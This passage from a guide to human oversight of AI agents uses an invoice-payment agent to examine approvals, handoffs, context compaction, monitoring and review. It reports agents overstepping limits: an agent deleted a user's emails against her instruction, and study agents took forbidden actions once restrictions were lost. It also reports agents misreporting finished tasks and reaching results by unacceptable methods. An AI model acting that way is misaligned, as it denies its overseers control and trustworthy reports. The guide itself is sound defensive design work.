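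For the invoice batch, the harness could freeze the payment list and compute a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one digit. The clerk's screen would show the frozen list, not the agent's description of it. Just before paying, the payment software would compute the fingerprint again and refuse the batch if the two codes differed. Without this check, after the clerk approved the list, the agent could change an account number it thought was mistyped, and nobody would review the new number.

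The approval should also work only once. Suppose the bank receives the batch but its confirmation gets lost. The agent may conclude that the payment failed and send the same list again. The fingerprint would match, the clerk's approval would still be on file, and the company would pay 212 invoices twice. If the first attempt uses up the approval, the harness has to check with the bank whether the payment went through before it can ask the clerk for a new approval.

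## Checking handoffs between agents, sessions and people

Once the clerk has approved the frozen payment list, software can check that nobody has altered it, but not whether the agent mentioned leaving twelve foreign bills off the list or explained why. The next worker learns about such omissions and the reasons for them only if somebody passes that information on.

### Four kinds of handoff

An agent can hand work to another agent, to its own next session or to a person, and a person can hand it back. A change of session is a handoff too, though it may not look like one because the same model carries on. When a long task reaches the limit on how much text the model can take in at once, the harness has the model summarise the work so far, removes most of the original text and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. The compaction prompt in *RECAP* (2026), a study of training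 agents for long tasks, tells the model to write a "handoff summary for another agent". The prompt lists progress, constraints, next steps and important data as things to include, but not doubts or who may approve what.

| Handoff | What easily gets lost | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent | Restrictions and the reasons for them | The payments agent gets a list of bills without the rule against paying for undelivered goods |
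| Session to session | Instructions the user gave once | The agent no longer has the clerk's request to ask before emailing a new address |
| Agent to person | Doubts and unfinished work | The clerk gets a tidy report that doesn't mention two guesses |
| Person to agent | What the person changed, and how far their permission extends | The clerk pays a bill by hand and the agent pays it again |

A handoff can also narrow the goal from "pay what we owe" to "pay this list". It can accidentally change authority too, if the payments agent treats the list as permission to pay. Passi and Singh warn that a person who receives the work can end up in a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for decisions they couldn't see.

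### How many failures come from coordination

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classified failures in 1,642 traces from seven systems of cooperating agents, most of which ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. About 32% of the failures fell under coordination between agents. But that includes 13.2 percentage points from agents whose actions didn't match their own reasoning, which can also happen to an agent working alone. Excluding those failures leaves about 19%. Withheld information accounted for only 0.85% of failures, perhaps because readers of a trace notice what an agent wrote more easily than what it left out.

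*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) suggests why coordination matters. It compared 3,211 failed debates between open-weight models with 500 successful ones. Coordination errors occurred in 53% of the failed debates and 14% of the successful ones, while reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both. The failed groups more often left mistakes uncorrected, and correct minority answers often disappeared as the others agreed. The study isn't a replication of the work by Cemri and colleagues, and its 53% isn't comparable with their 32% because one debate could contain several kinds of error. Agents in a debate also work on the same question, whereas the payments agent takes over a job it hasn't seen.

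Better notes would fix only some of these failures. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), pairs of agents failed at some tasks that one agent could solve alone, partly because they didn't ask their partners for missing facts. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that build other agents, separates three causes that a designer could easily confuse. For example, if the payments agent uses the wrong exchange rate, the first agent may have had the right rate and left it out, never obtained it from the clerk, or passed it on correctly to an agent that misapplied it. A better handoff record helps mainly in the first case.

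### Restrictions that survive only as remarks

A handoff can pass on a requirement but make it sound optional. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested office tasks with an unmet condition, such as a security review that had to happen before a document could be sent. One model identified the problem, a second step produced a handoff note, and another model call chose an action without seeing the original policy. The study used only the 1,296 runs in which the first model had correctly identified the restriction.

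The receiving model never chose a forbidden action when the note kept the restriction intact, but it chose one in 60.8% of runs when the note left the approval for someone downstream to handle. In one example, the note still mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality to complete later.

The researchers then repaired 64 of these notes by adding four facts: the action must stop, what has to happen first, who can settle it, and what the agent may do meanwhile. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Leaving out the explicit stop brought them back to 7%, while leaving out any one of the other facts did not. In a related test, adding only the unmet condition still left forbidden actions at 73.4%. For the payments agent, "Do not pay the foreign bills until the clerk approves a rate; leave them out of the batch" is therefore a much better restriction than "The rate is not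 approved."

Telling the receiving model to check its authorisation also cut forbidden actions, to 1.6%. The instruction didn't change the note, though, so the next agent to read it would have the same problem.

These rates would probably be lower in ordinary work, because the tasks were synthetic and the receiving model was told to trust the note and not to let mere caveats stop it. Models also differed greatly. Across all conditions in the main experiment, GPT-5.4 mini never took a forbidden action, while one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro took one in 58% of runs.

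### Instructions lost in compaction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent started deleting emails. Messages from her phone telling it to stop had no effect, so she ran to the computer to stop it. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Yue says that compaction had lost her instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes this explanation to her and offers no independent finding.

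An experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that her explanation is plausible. An agent was given the same kind of instruction and inbox in 100 sessions, and it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards the user sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing (37%). When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Apparently, a summary that has turned "suggest deletions" into "delete emails" can mislead an agent even when the user has repeated the restriction.

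Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found the same pattern with seven other models. None broke a rule while the full conversation was available, but after compaction they did so in 30% of runs. Chen used very short summaries, which lose more information. How often agents broke the rules depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. They broke them in 7% to 13% of runs with summaries by GLM-5.1, and in 33% to 93% with summaries by DeepSeek V4.

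Violations of organisation-specific rules rose most, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms, such as not revealing secrets, which models often follow without being told. The invoice company's ban on paying accounts that were not on file last month is an organisation-specific rule, which a model wouldn't apply unless told to.

Real conversations show a similar imbalance. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) traced 269 user instructions through compaction in 44 coding sessions. The summaries lost 6.2% of instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often rediscover the first kind from its files, while a restriction may exist only in the conversation. The losses also accumulate: on a benchmark with three rules against cheating, nearly one rule was missing after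 the first compaction and nearly two by the tenth, even though the prompt for the summaries asked for constraints. The study didn't measure whether the losses in real sessions caused harm.

The remedy is to keep restrictions out of the text that gets summarised. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which holds standing instructions and which the harness preserved. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any restriction to a separate list, which the harness attached to the summary. The list kept more than 90% of restrictions, while ordinary summaries kept an average of 17%. Agents given the list complied in 93% to 96% of test questions. That rate is good but too low to rely on for payments, so the harness still has to enforce the most important limits.

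### What the sender never worked out

Even an honest and complete note contains only what its writer has understood. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured this with 56 small text games whose rules the agents had to discover. One agent played a game eight times and remembered everything. In a separate chain, eight agents played it once each and passed on a 300-character note, which was long enough to hold the game's full rules. The chain got about as far as the single agent had after four plays.

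Further tests located the loss. These are the results for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where its loss was largest:

| What the next agent received | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and the latest game | 1.65 |
| An equally long note based on the full record of all games | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Nothing, because one agent played throughout | 4.24 |

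Changing the agent caused no loss. Writing each note from the previous one accounted for 1.82 of the 2.59 points lost in the chain (70%). An observation that means little alone may reveal a rule when combined with a later one, but by then the notes no longer contain it. Asking the writer to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open did not help (1.57). So a fixed form can preserve known restrictions, but it can't supply an insight the sender never had. Companies should keep the full trace and write every new summary from it.

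### When a person takes over

Research on people taking over from machines often measures speed, for example in driving simulators where an automated car asks the driver to resume control. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) found that 26 drivers under no time pressure took from about 2 to 26 seconds to do so. In *"Take over!"* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013), drivers had five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle, and those with less time reacted sooner but handled the situation worse. *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers' steering took some 35 to 40 seconds to settle after they resumed control, so a person can be in control of a car before being ready to drive it.

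Air France flight 447 crashed mainly because its pilots lacked information and skill, not because they took over too slowly. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of the Airbus A330 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. A copilot took the controls within about a second, but he pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled (its wings no longer produced enough lift). It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

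France's accident investigator, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 final report that the crew never recognised the stall. The out-of-the-loop problem partly explains this, since the pilots had little practice flying by hand at high altitude. But the BEA also faulted the cockpit displays, which did not clearly show the airspeed disagreement that the computers had detected. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection. As in Liu's games, his copilots had not diagnosed the problem, so they could tell him only that they had lost control and didn't understand why.

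Hospitals provide the best evidence that a structured handover can help. I-PASS is a format for doctors changing shifts. The outgoing doctor states how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what remains to be done and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor repeats the main points back. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) covers 10,740 admissions at nine North American children's hospitals, in the six months before and the six months after they introduced I-PASS.

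Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable injuries from care fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions, while unpreventable injuries hardly changed, as one would expect if better information caused the improvement. Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient, so the gain did not come from spending more time on them.

The study had no control hospitals, and errors fell clearly at only six of the nine hospitals studied. The hospitals also trained their doctors and had senior staff observe handovers, so the form alone may achieve much less. Hospitals in Ontario introduced surgical checklists with less intensive preparation, and their results are a reason to expect this.

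The findings about information matter more for an invoice clerk, because the payment batch can wait. The clerk can also see only what the agent and the harness provide, unlike a driver, who can see the obstacle through the windscreen.

### A procedure for handoffs

Very little direct evidence exists on people reviewing agents' handoffs. The experiments on lost restrictions had no human reviewers, and I-PASS involved doctors handing patients to other doctors. Nobody appears to have measured how often a person reading an agent's handoff note would notice a missing restriction, so the following procedure is reasonable but untested.

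1. **Fill in a fixed record.** It contains the goal, the restrictions, the current state, open doubts and the next irreversible action. The harness copies the goal and restrictions word for word from what the person approved, and takes the state from the live systems. The agent writes the doubts from the full trace, with links to the evidence. Each restriction includes who can lift it and what to do until then.
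2. **Have the receiver confirm it.** Before the harness grants access, the receiver states the next irreversible action and the conditions for it. An agent can do this in a form that a program compares with the record. A person should supply a figure they have to look up.
3. **Check routine transfers automatically.** A program compares totals, restrictions and permissions on both sides, and stops the transfer if a field is missing. It also carries over running totals, since a cumulative violation could otherwise slip through when the new agent starts counting from zero.
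4. **Call a person only for wider authority or conflicting information.** The receiver might be allowed to do something the sender was not, or the record might disagree with the accounts.

Asking a person to read every note would create another stream of mostly harmless requests. The automatic checks use almost no resources, but an agent that repeats a restriction correctly may still break it, so the harness must keep blocking forbidden actions after the handoff.

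### The two invoice handoffs

The records for the invoice task might look like this:

| Field | To the payments agent | To the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pay the approved invoices for delivered goods | Settle the rest of this month's invoices |
| Restrictions | Pay only in dollars and only the frozen list. If an entry has changed, stop and ask the clerk | Pay nothing before delivery. Keep the duplicate records until the auditor releases them |
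| State | 212 invoices on the list, none paid | 212 paid, 35 awaiting goods, 12 in foreign currencies, 41 marked as duplicates |
| Open doubts | Three supplier accounts changed this week | Two "duplicates" have different delivery dates |
| Next irreversible action | The payment batch | Permanent removal of the 41 duplicates |

The payments agent can queue payments and the first agent can't, so the handoff widens authority and a person has to be involved. The harness can avoid an extra request by letting the payments agent read the list at the handoff, but giving it permission to queue payments only when the clerk approves the batch. The clerk sees the three changed accounts on the approval screen.

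Before that, the payments agent counts the invoices on the list and adds up their amounts, and a program compares both results with the first agent's figures. If they match, the transfer needs no further attention. If the live accounts show that someone has already paid one of the 212, the clerk gets a question about that invoice only. After the batch, the payments agent has to report back. *RobotUse* (2026), which describes a main agent that delegates to assistants, has a useful format for this report: the outcome, the reason for it, any changes made along the way and any remaining issues.

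The clerk confirms the final handoff by checking that the ledger shows 47 unpaid invoices, 35 awaiting goods and 12 in foreign currencies. The clerk also has to decide what to do about the two doubtful duplicates before anyone can remove them. If the agent never noticed the mismatch at step 31, it would not be among the doubts, so the clerk needs access to the invoices and orders as well as the record.

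Suppose the clerk then sets an exchange rate, pays the most urgent foreign bill by hand and returns the rest to the agent. If the clerk types only "continue", the agent might pay all 12 bills, or take the message as permission to remove the duplicates. The new record should list the 11 remaining bills, the approved rate and the clerk's payment. Before the agent resumes, the harness cancels earlier approvals and rereads the live accounts. The 11 payments then need the clerk's approval as a new batch.

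## Watching routine steps and reviewing the finished work

Checks on the plan, the payment batch and the handoffs don't cover the 50 steps in which the invoice agent matches bills to orders in its working copy. None of these steps costs money by itself, but they produce the payment list, so someone or something has to find their mistakes before the batch goes out.

### Watching an agent work

Watching every step takes more attention than most people can give. Passi and Singh describe a test in which researchers asked five cooperating agents which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, and the answer is just two city names. Someone who watches live also has to keep up with the agents.

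The problem grows with the number of agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Few clerks face that much reading yet, because Anthropic uses agents more heavily than most companies.

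*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) points out that many users don't want to watch an agent run. Watching may not help much either. In the experiment by He and colleagues, letting people correct each action clearly improved results on only one task in six.

A person can watch a few well-chosen signs instead of every step. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on its own work. In one task, the agent had to work out from video when a fruit fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. A researcher, called Ryo in the primer, plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposition. If they don't, Ryo can see within seconds that something has already gone wrong.

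The harness could give the invoice clerk a similar sign by counting the matched, doubtful and duplicate invoices as the agent works. If the agent marks 150 invoices as duplicates, up from 40 last month, the clerk should check them.

Some errors leave such signs unchanged. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB, another language common in laboratories, starts at one. An agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs and the plot looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment. The invoice agent could make the same kind of mistake by reading each delivery note one row too low in a spreadsheet, and all the totals would still be correct.

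### When users interrupt

A user who relies on interrupting an agent doesn't have to act until they see a reason to. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports field data from Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, in which new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%, and they also interrupted more often.

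Part of this pattern may have little to do with skill. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may have changed the setting to suit their preferences. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This doesn't contradict the higher interruption rate among experienced users, because one figure tracks a company over time and the other compares users with different amounts of experience. The fall could mean that the agent needed less correction or that people were paying less attention, so a company can't use the number of interruptions to judge how well its staff oversee an agent.

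For the matching steps, a late interruption is usually good enough, since it only means redoing some work. The clerk should have a stop button, but the process should not rely on the clerk pressing it.

### Questions from the agent

When an agent asks about things it is unsure of, the user doesn't have to notice the problem first. On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted in 7.1%, according to a summary of Anthropic's study by the software company Cosmic.

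Users often can't interrupt at the right moment because they don't know the agent is making a choice. In *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), four blind or low-vision people used a web agent for a week. The agent reported completing 484 tasks, but it completed only 189 of them correctly. In 182 of the others, the request left a choice open and the agent made it without asking. For example, one participant wanted the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several flavours at the same price. Interviews showed that in 95% of such situations, participants never realised there were other options. A sighted clerk who does other work while the agent runs could miss these options just as easily.

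Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that pauses at such choices. At each step, it generates questions about what the user might have left open and answers them from the request, the current page and its earlier actions. If it finds an open choice, it checks whether it has gathered enough information for the user to decide. In the sparkling water task, it should sort the products by price before asking, so it can show the user which flavours tie for cheapest.

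The researchers tested several agents on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause. Operator is a web agent from OpenAI.

| Agent | Share of needed pauses it made | Share of its pauses that were right | Success when a pause was needed | Success when no pause was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to pause when a choice was unclear | 19% | 60% | 18% | 33% |
| Operator | 59% | 59% | 51% | 56% |
| Morae | 70% | 60% | 66% | 45% |

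Telling an agent to ask when unsure therefore achieved very little. Morae did much better, but it still missed three in ten of the needed pauses, and two in five of its pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong step. It also did worse than Operator on tasks that needed no pause. The scoring was strict: a pause one step early counted as a mistake and an unnecessary pause counted as a failed task, though a real user would lose only a few seconds. Morae ran on GPT-4o, so current agents may recognise open choices more reliably.

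Someone also has to be available to answer the agent's questions. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, criticises a July 2026 release of the product that waited 60 seconds for an answer and then let the agent continue without one. Continuing could be reasonable in a working copy, provided the agent records what it assumed and the clerk sees the assumption before any payment. If the question is whether to pay, the agent must not pay without an answer.

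The invoice agent can group its doubtful cases into one request, as with the foreign bills. In the first study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, some participants wanted the agent to ask several questions in one interruption.

Asking a person doesn't guarantee an independent judgement. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) observes that people usually assume experts who work with an agent still make the important decisions. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 professional analysts. For each of four decisions in a data analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The analysts, who didn't know this, chose the agent's option 86% of the time. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, but 77% repeated the agent's arguments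 when they explained their choices.

The trial shows how strongly an agent can influence the answer to its own question, which is another reason to let the clerk see the documents for a doubtful invoice before the agent's proposal. We can't infer from it how often experts would accept a bad suggestion, because both options were defensible and following the agent was not a mistake.

### Reviewing a finished answer

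*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, reports three studies of how well people check the work of an agent called Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked for a large technology company.

In the first study, each person supervised three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none reached the right answer. Some had doubts but didn't pursue them. One person saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

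The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the steps in order. A short text with links to screenshots explained the answer. A specification listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, for example that the family would bring no guests.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
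| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People did worst on wrong answers with the flowchart, which focused most on the agent's process. But each summary was used with a different set of three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. The specification also took people more than two minutes longer.

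For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
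| Confidence when people recognised a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is 2 judgements out of 48. The published averages also imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers.

People who missed an error with the new interface were, on average, more confident than those who found one. With so few judgements, the difference could be due to chance. Even so, a company shouldn't treat a clerk's confidence as evidence that the work is right.

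### Why a reasonable process misleads

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." Judging an answer this way works less well for an agent that usually chooses sensible steps but makes mistakes in carrying them out than for a colleague, whose strange methods often lead to strange results. For example, visiting the aquarium's website, finding the prices and multiplying by four is a good procedure, but it gives a wrong answer if the agent guesses one of the prices.

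Suppose 90% of an agent's answers are right, and its steps look reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. A reviewer who sees reasonable steps should then raise their estimate that the answer is right from 90% to only about 91%. These figures are invented, but the reasoning applies whenever right and wrong answers come from similar-looking steps.

A summary makes this worse because it leaves out the details in which the two differ. The full trace contains those details, but participants found it too long and repetitive to read closely. Many checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

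Reviewers also mainly see what the agent did, but the error may be something it didn't do, such as open a page or consider another source. Participants liked the lists of assumptions for this reason. But the new interface relied on the agent's own judgment of which requirements it had met, so a requirement the agent wrongly judged as met got a green tick. The ticks may have contributed to the false confidence.

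People probably review less well in practice than they did in the third study. Participants knew their job was to judge the answer, and they could use a browser to do the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

### Showing evidence instead of steps

Most steps in an agent's trace don't help a reviewer check its answer. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 web agent runs averaging about 12 steps each. Only about three steps per run contained anything a reviewer needed to verify the answer. The rest were mostly page loading, scrolling and failed attempts.

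The HANSEL system uses a language model to pick out the pages that the agent's answer depends on. It reopens these pages live, with the agent's search terms and filters in place, and highlights the relevant parts. If an agent looking for flats in Detroit has searched in neighbouring Highland Park instead, the reviewer can see the wrong location, correct it on the page and get new results.

Fourteen people used HANSEL for four tasks. For four others, they used an ordinary interface that showed the answer, the source links and the full trace. They had to submit a correct answer, so when the agent was wrong, they had to notice the error and fix its work.

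| | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct submission | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct submissions | 75% | 82% |
| Correct submissions when the agent was wrong | 61% | 68% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The time savings are well supported, but the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also saw some participants check only that the agent had taken the expected actions, without checking whether it had carried them out correctly. HANSEL's model missed about one in seven pages containing evidence, and it can't show a page that the agent never opened.

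Both HANSEL and the interface by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made reviewers faster and more confident without clearly making them more accurate. The time saved is still useful, because a clerk who needs 130 seconds per item instead of 168 can check about 29% more items in an hour. The screen could show each invoice with its order and delivery note, highlighting the matching lines, instead of the agent's account of how it matched them.

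### A right answer from an unacceptable method

Even a reviewer who judges every result correctly can miss a serious fault. In another of the laboratory's tasks, researchers had filmed flies while a small light turned on and off, and the agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate averages for each fly and then average those across the group. The agent instead used one fly with a lot of tracking data to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the result fell within the laboratory's tolerance and passed.

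Passi and Singh report that the team found the problem only by reviewing how the agent had reached the result. Ryo called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong." With a different group of flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer.

The invoice agent could similarly compare only the first line of each invoice with the delivery note and assume the other lines match. If every delivery is complete this month, the payment list will be correct, but next month the company might pay for goods that never arrived.

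Whether the agent's method matters depends on how people will use it. If someone has independently confirmed all 212 payments, it does the company no harm this month if the agent got them right by luck. But a correct list isn't enough if the company intends to run the agent again, or if an auditor asks how the deliveries were verified. In science the method always matters, because other researchers have to be able to rely on it.

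Reviewers can test the agent's method by asking for intermediate results that only the right method would produce. Asking for an explanation is a poor test, because the explanation can be incomplete or wrong. In the fly task, the intermediate results are the averages for each fly. For the invoices, they are the ordered, delivered and billed quantities on every line, which a program can compare with the original documents. The harness can also count the lines the agent read. If the agent read only 300 of 1,900 invoice lines, it can't have compared them all.

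### Checking a random sample

Random sampling gives the clerk a way to examine the work closely without examining all of it. None of these studies tested it on agents, so the case for it rests on arithmetic. If a share *f* of the invoices contain a fault, the clerk recognises a fault with probability *q*, and the sample contains *k* invoices, then the chance of finding at least one fault is roughly:

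1 − (1 − *fq*)^*k*

Suppose that the clerk checks 20 of the 300 invoices and recognises half of the faults.

| Fault | Invoices affected | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Every delivery note read one row too low | 300 | almost 100% |
| A wrong rule for partial deliveries | 30 | 64% |
| The single mismatch at step 31 | 1 | 3% |

Sampling is therefore good at finding faults in the agent's method, which tend to affect many invoices, but almost useless for finding an isolated mistake. A reviewer would easily spot the row error that leaves every total unchanged by checking a handful of invoices. The scope rule in the approved plan is a better way to catch the mismatch at step 31, because the harness applies it to every payment.

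A clean sample is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a clerk who never misses a fault finds none in 20 invoices, as many as 14% of all the invoices could still be faulty, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the clerk misses half of the faults, that figure could be about 28%.

The harness should choose the sample only after the agent has finished matching, so that the agent can't treat those invoices differently. The clerk should match each sampled invoice from the original documents before seeing the agent's answer. The clerk could also check the largest invoices, but only in addition to the sample. Suppliers may handle large invoices more carefully, so their fault rate may differ from the rest.

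### When review at the end is enough

Nobody needs to supervise the steps themselves if the work meets three conditions.

1. **Its effects are contained.** Nothing outside the working area has changed, and no irreversible action will use the result before the review.
2. **Someone can test the result independently.** The test uses a source other than the agent's own account, and an unacceptable method would fail it.
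3. **Redoing the work is cheap.** This includes the delay as well as the computing cost.

The laboratory's fly task met the first and third conditions but failed the second, because its test accepted a lucky result. If the invoice agent needs six hours and the payments are due tonight, the matching task fails the third condition, and a scheduled midway check may be worthwhile. If the agent can write to the live accounts, the task fails the first condition, and the company should fix that access before it considers reviewers.

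The 50 matching steps can meet all three, but only if the review comes before the payment batch. "The end" has to mean the end of the reversible work, because a review after the final report would find wrong payments that have already gone out. The company could arrange it like this:

- While the agent works, a program watches for repeated failures and unusual counts. The clerk does other work and can stop the run at any time.
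- The agent collects its questions and asks them together. If the clerk doesn't answer, it leaves those invoices off the payment list.
- When the matching is finished, a program checks the supplier, quantities and prices on every invoice against the original documents.
- The clerk matches 20 random invoices independently. If one differs from the agent's answer, the clerk finds out why before approving any payment.

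At 90 seconds per invoice, checking the sample takes half an hour, which costs $20 at the clerk's assumed rate of $40 an hour. If a wrong rule would cost the company $3,000 and the clerk has a 64% chance of finding it, the check is worthwhile when the agent applies such a rule in more than about 1 run in 100. A company whose programs already test every rule could reasonably check fewer invoices.

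The final report needs a different review. Anyone can correct its text, but it describes payments that nobody can take back, and managers may act on it. The clerk should compare its figures with the bank statement and the ledger, since the agent may report 212 payments even though the bank rejected one of them. The agent should also list in the report what it assumed and what it could not find. If it lists six deliveries that it treated as complete because their notes were unreadable, the clerk can phone those suppliers before the company closes its books for the month.

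## Assembling and testing an oversight design

This table combines the checks for the separate phases into one design for the invoice agent. The last two columns give the clerk's working time for each check and what the harness does if the clerk doesn't respond.

| Phase | Likely fault | Automatic check | Human role | Evidence shown | Time allowed | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
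| Brief and plan | A rule that pays for undelivered goods | Compares requested permissions with the usual ones | Corrects the rules, approves the limits | Assumptions, rules and limits | 5 min | The agent doesn't start |
| Reversible work: open questions | A guess about an unclear invoice | Supplier, quantity and price on every line | Answers one group of questions | Bill, order and delivery note, then the agent's proposal | 5 min | Those invoices stay off the list |
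| Reversible work: sample | A faulty matching method | Counts the lines the agent read | Matches 20 random invoices | Original documents only | 30 min | The batch waits |
| Irreversible action: email with attachment | Disclosure of bank details | Recipient on file, sources of the attachment | Approves or refuses | Recipient, contents and sources | 1 min | The email stays in the outbox |
| Irreversible action: payment batch | Wrong payee or amount | Live accounts, ceilings, fingerprint | Approves the frozen list | Total, new payees, changed accounts | 10 min | Payments wait, and a second person gets the request |
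| Handoffs | A lost restriction | Compares both sides' records | Settles conflicts and doubtful duplicates | Ledger and original documents | 3 min | The receiver can only read, and duplicates stay |
| Delivery | A report that doesn't match events | Compares it with the bank statement | Checks figures and assumptions | Statement, ledger, list of assumptions | 6 min | The books stay open |

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a framework for agents that operate a computer, argues that a designer should assign some form of oversight to payments, deletions, passwords, permission changes and messages, though the form may differ for each. A table that left out passwords and permission changes would not meet this standard; in the design here, the harness refuses both.

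Silence never counts as approval in this design. A late payment may bring a fee, so if the clerk doesn't respond, the request should go to a second person well before the payments are due. That person needs the same documents as the clerk so that they know as much about the decision.

### What each design would cost

The figures in the comparison below are invented unless they come from a study. All three designs run the same automatic checks, so the chances given apply only to faults that those checks miss. The clerk's time costs $40 an hour, as before.

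- **Uniform approval.** The clerk answers 55 requests at 30 seconds each and catches 14% of every kind of fault, which is roughly what Anthropic's testers achieved with obviously dangerous commands.
- **End review only.** After the payments have gone out, the clerk matches 20 random invoices and checks the report, which takes 36 minutes. The company recovers half of the money lost to any fault the clerk finds, but can't undo a dangerous action.
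- **Phase-targeted oversight.** The clerk spends the 60 minutes in the table, matches the 20 invoices before payment, and catches half of the dangerous actions on the approval screens. The plan, questions, handoffs and report take 19 of those minutes, and the comparison credits them with no savings at all.

In both designs that use a sample, the clerk recognises half of the sample's faulty invoices. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for that figure. In its experiment, 36 people who knew basic Python completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. They fixed 75% on a billing task in which the agent ignored refunds, and 8% on the hardest task.

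| Fault | Chance per run | Loss if missed | Expected loss: uniform approval | Expected loss: end review | Expected loss: phase-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule affecting 30 invoices | 10% | $3,000 | $258 | $204 | $108 |
| One wrong payment | 10% | $500 | $43 | $49 | $48 |
| Dangerous action, such as emailing out bank details | 1% | $20,000 | $172 | $200 | $100 |
| All faults | | | $473 | $453 | $256 |
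| Clerk's time | | | $18 (27.5 min) | $24 (36 min) | $40 (60 min) |
| **Total per run** | | | **$491** | **$477** | **$296** |

Without any human review, the expected loss would be $550. The phase-targeted design is the cheapest, but it takes more than twice as much of the clerk's time as uniform approval.

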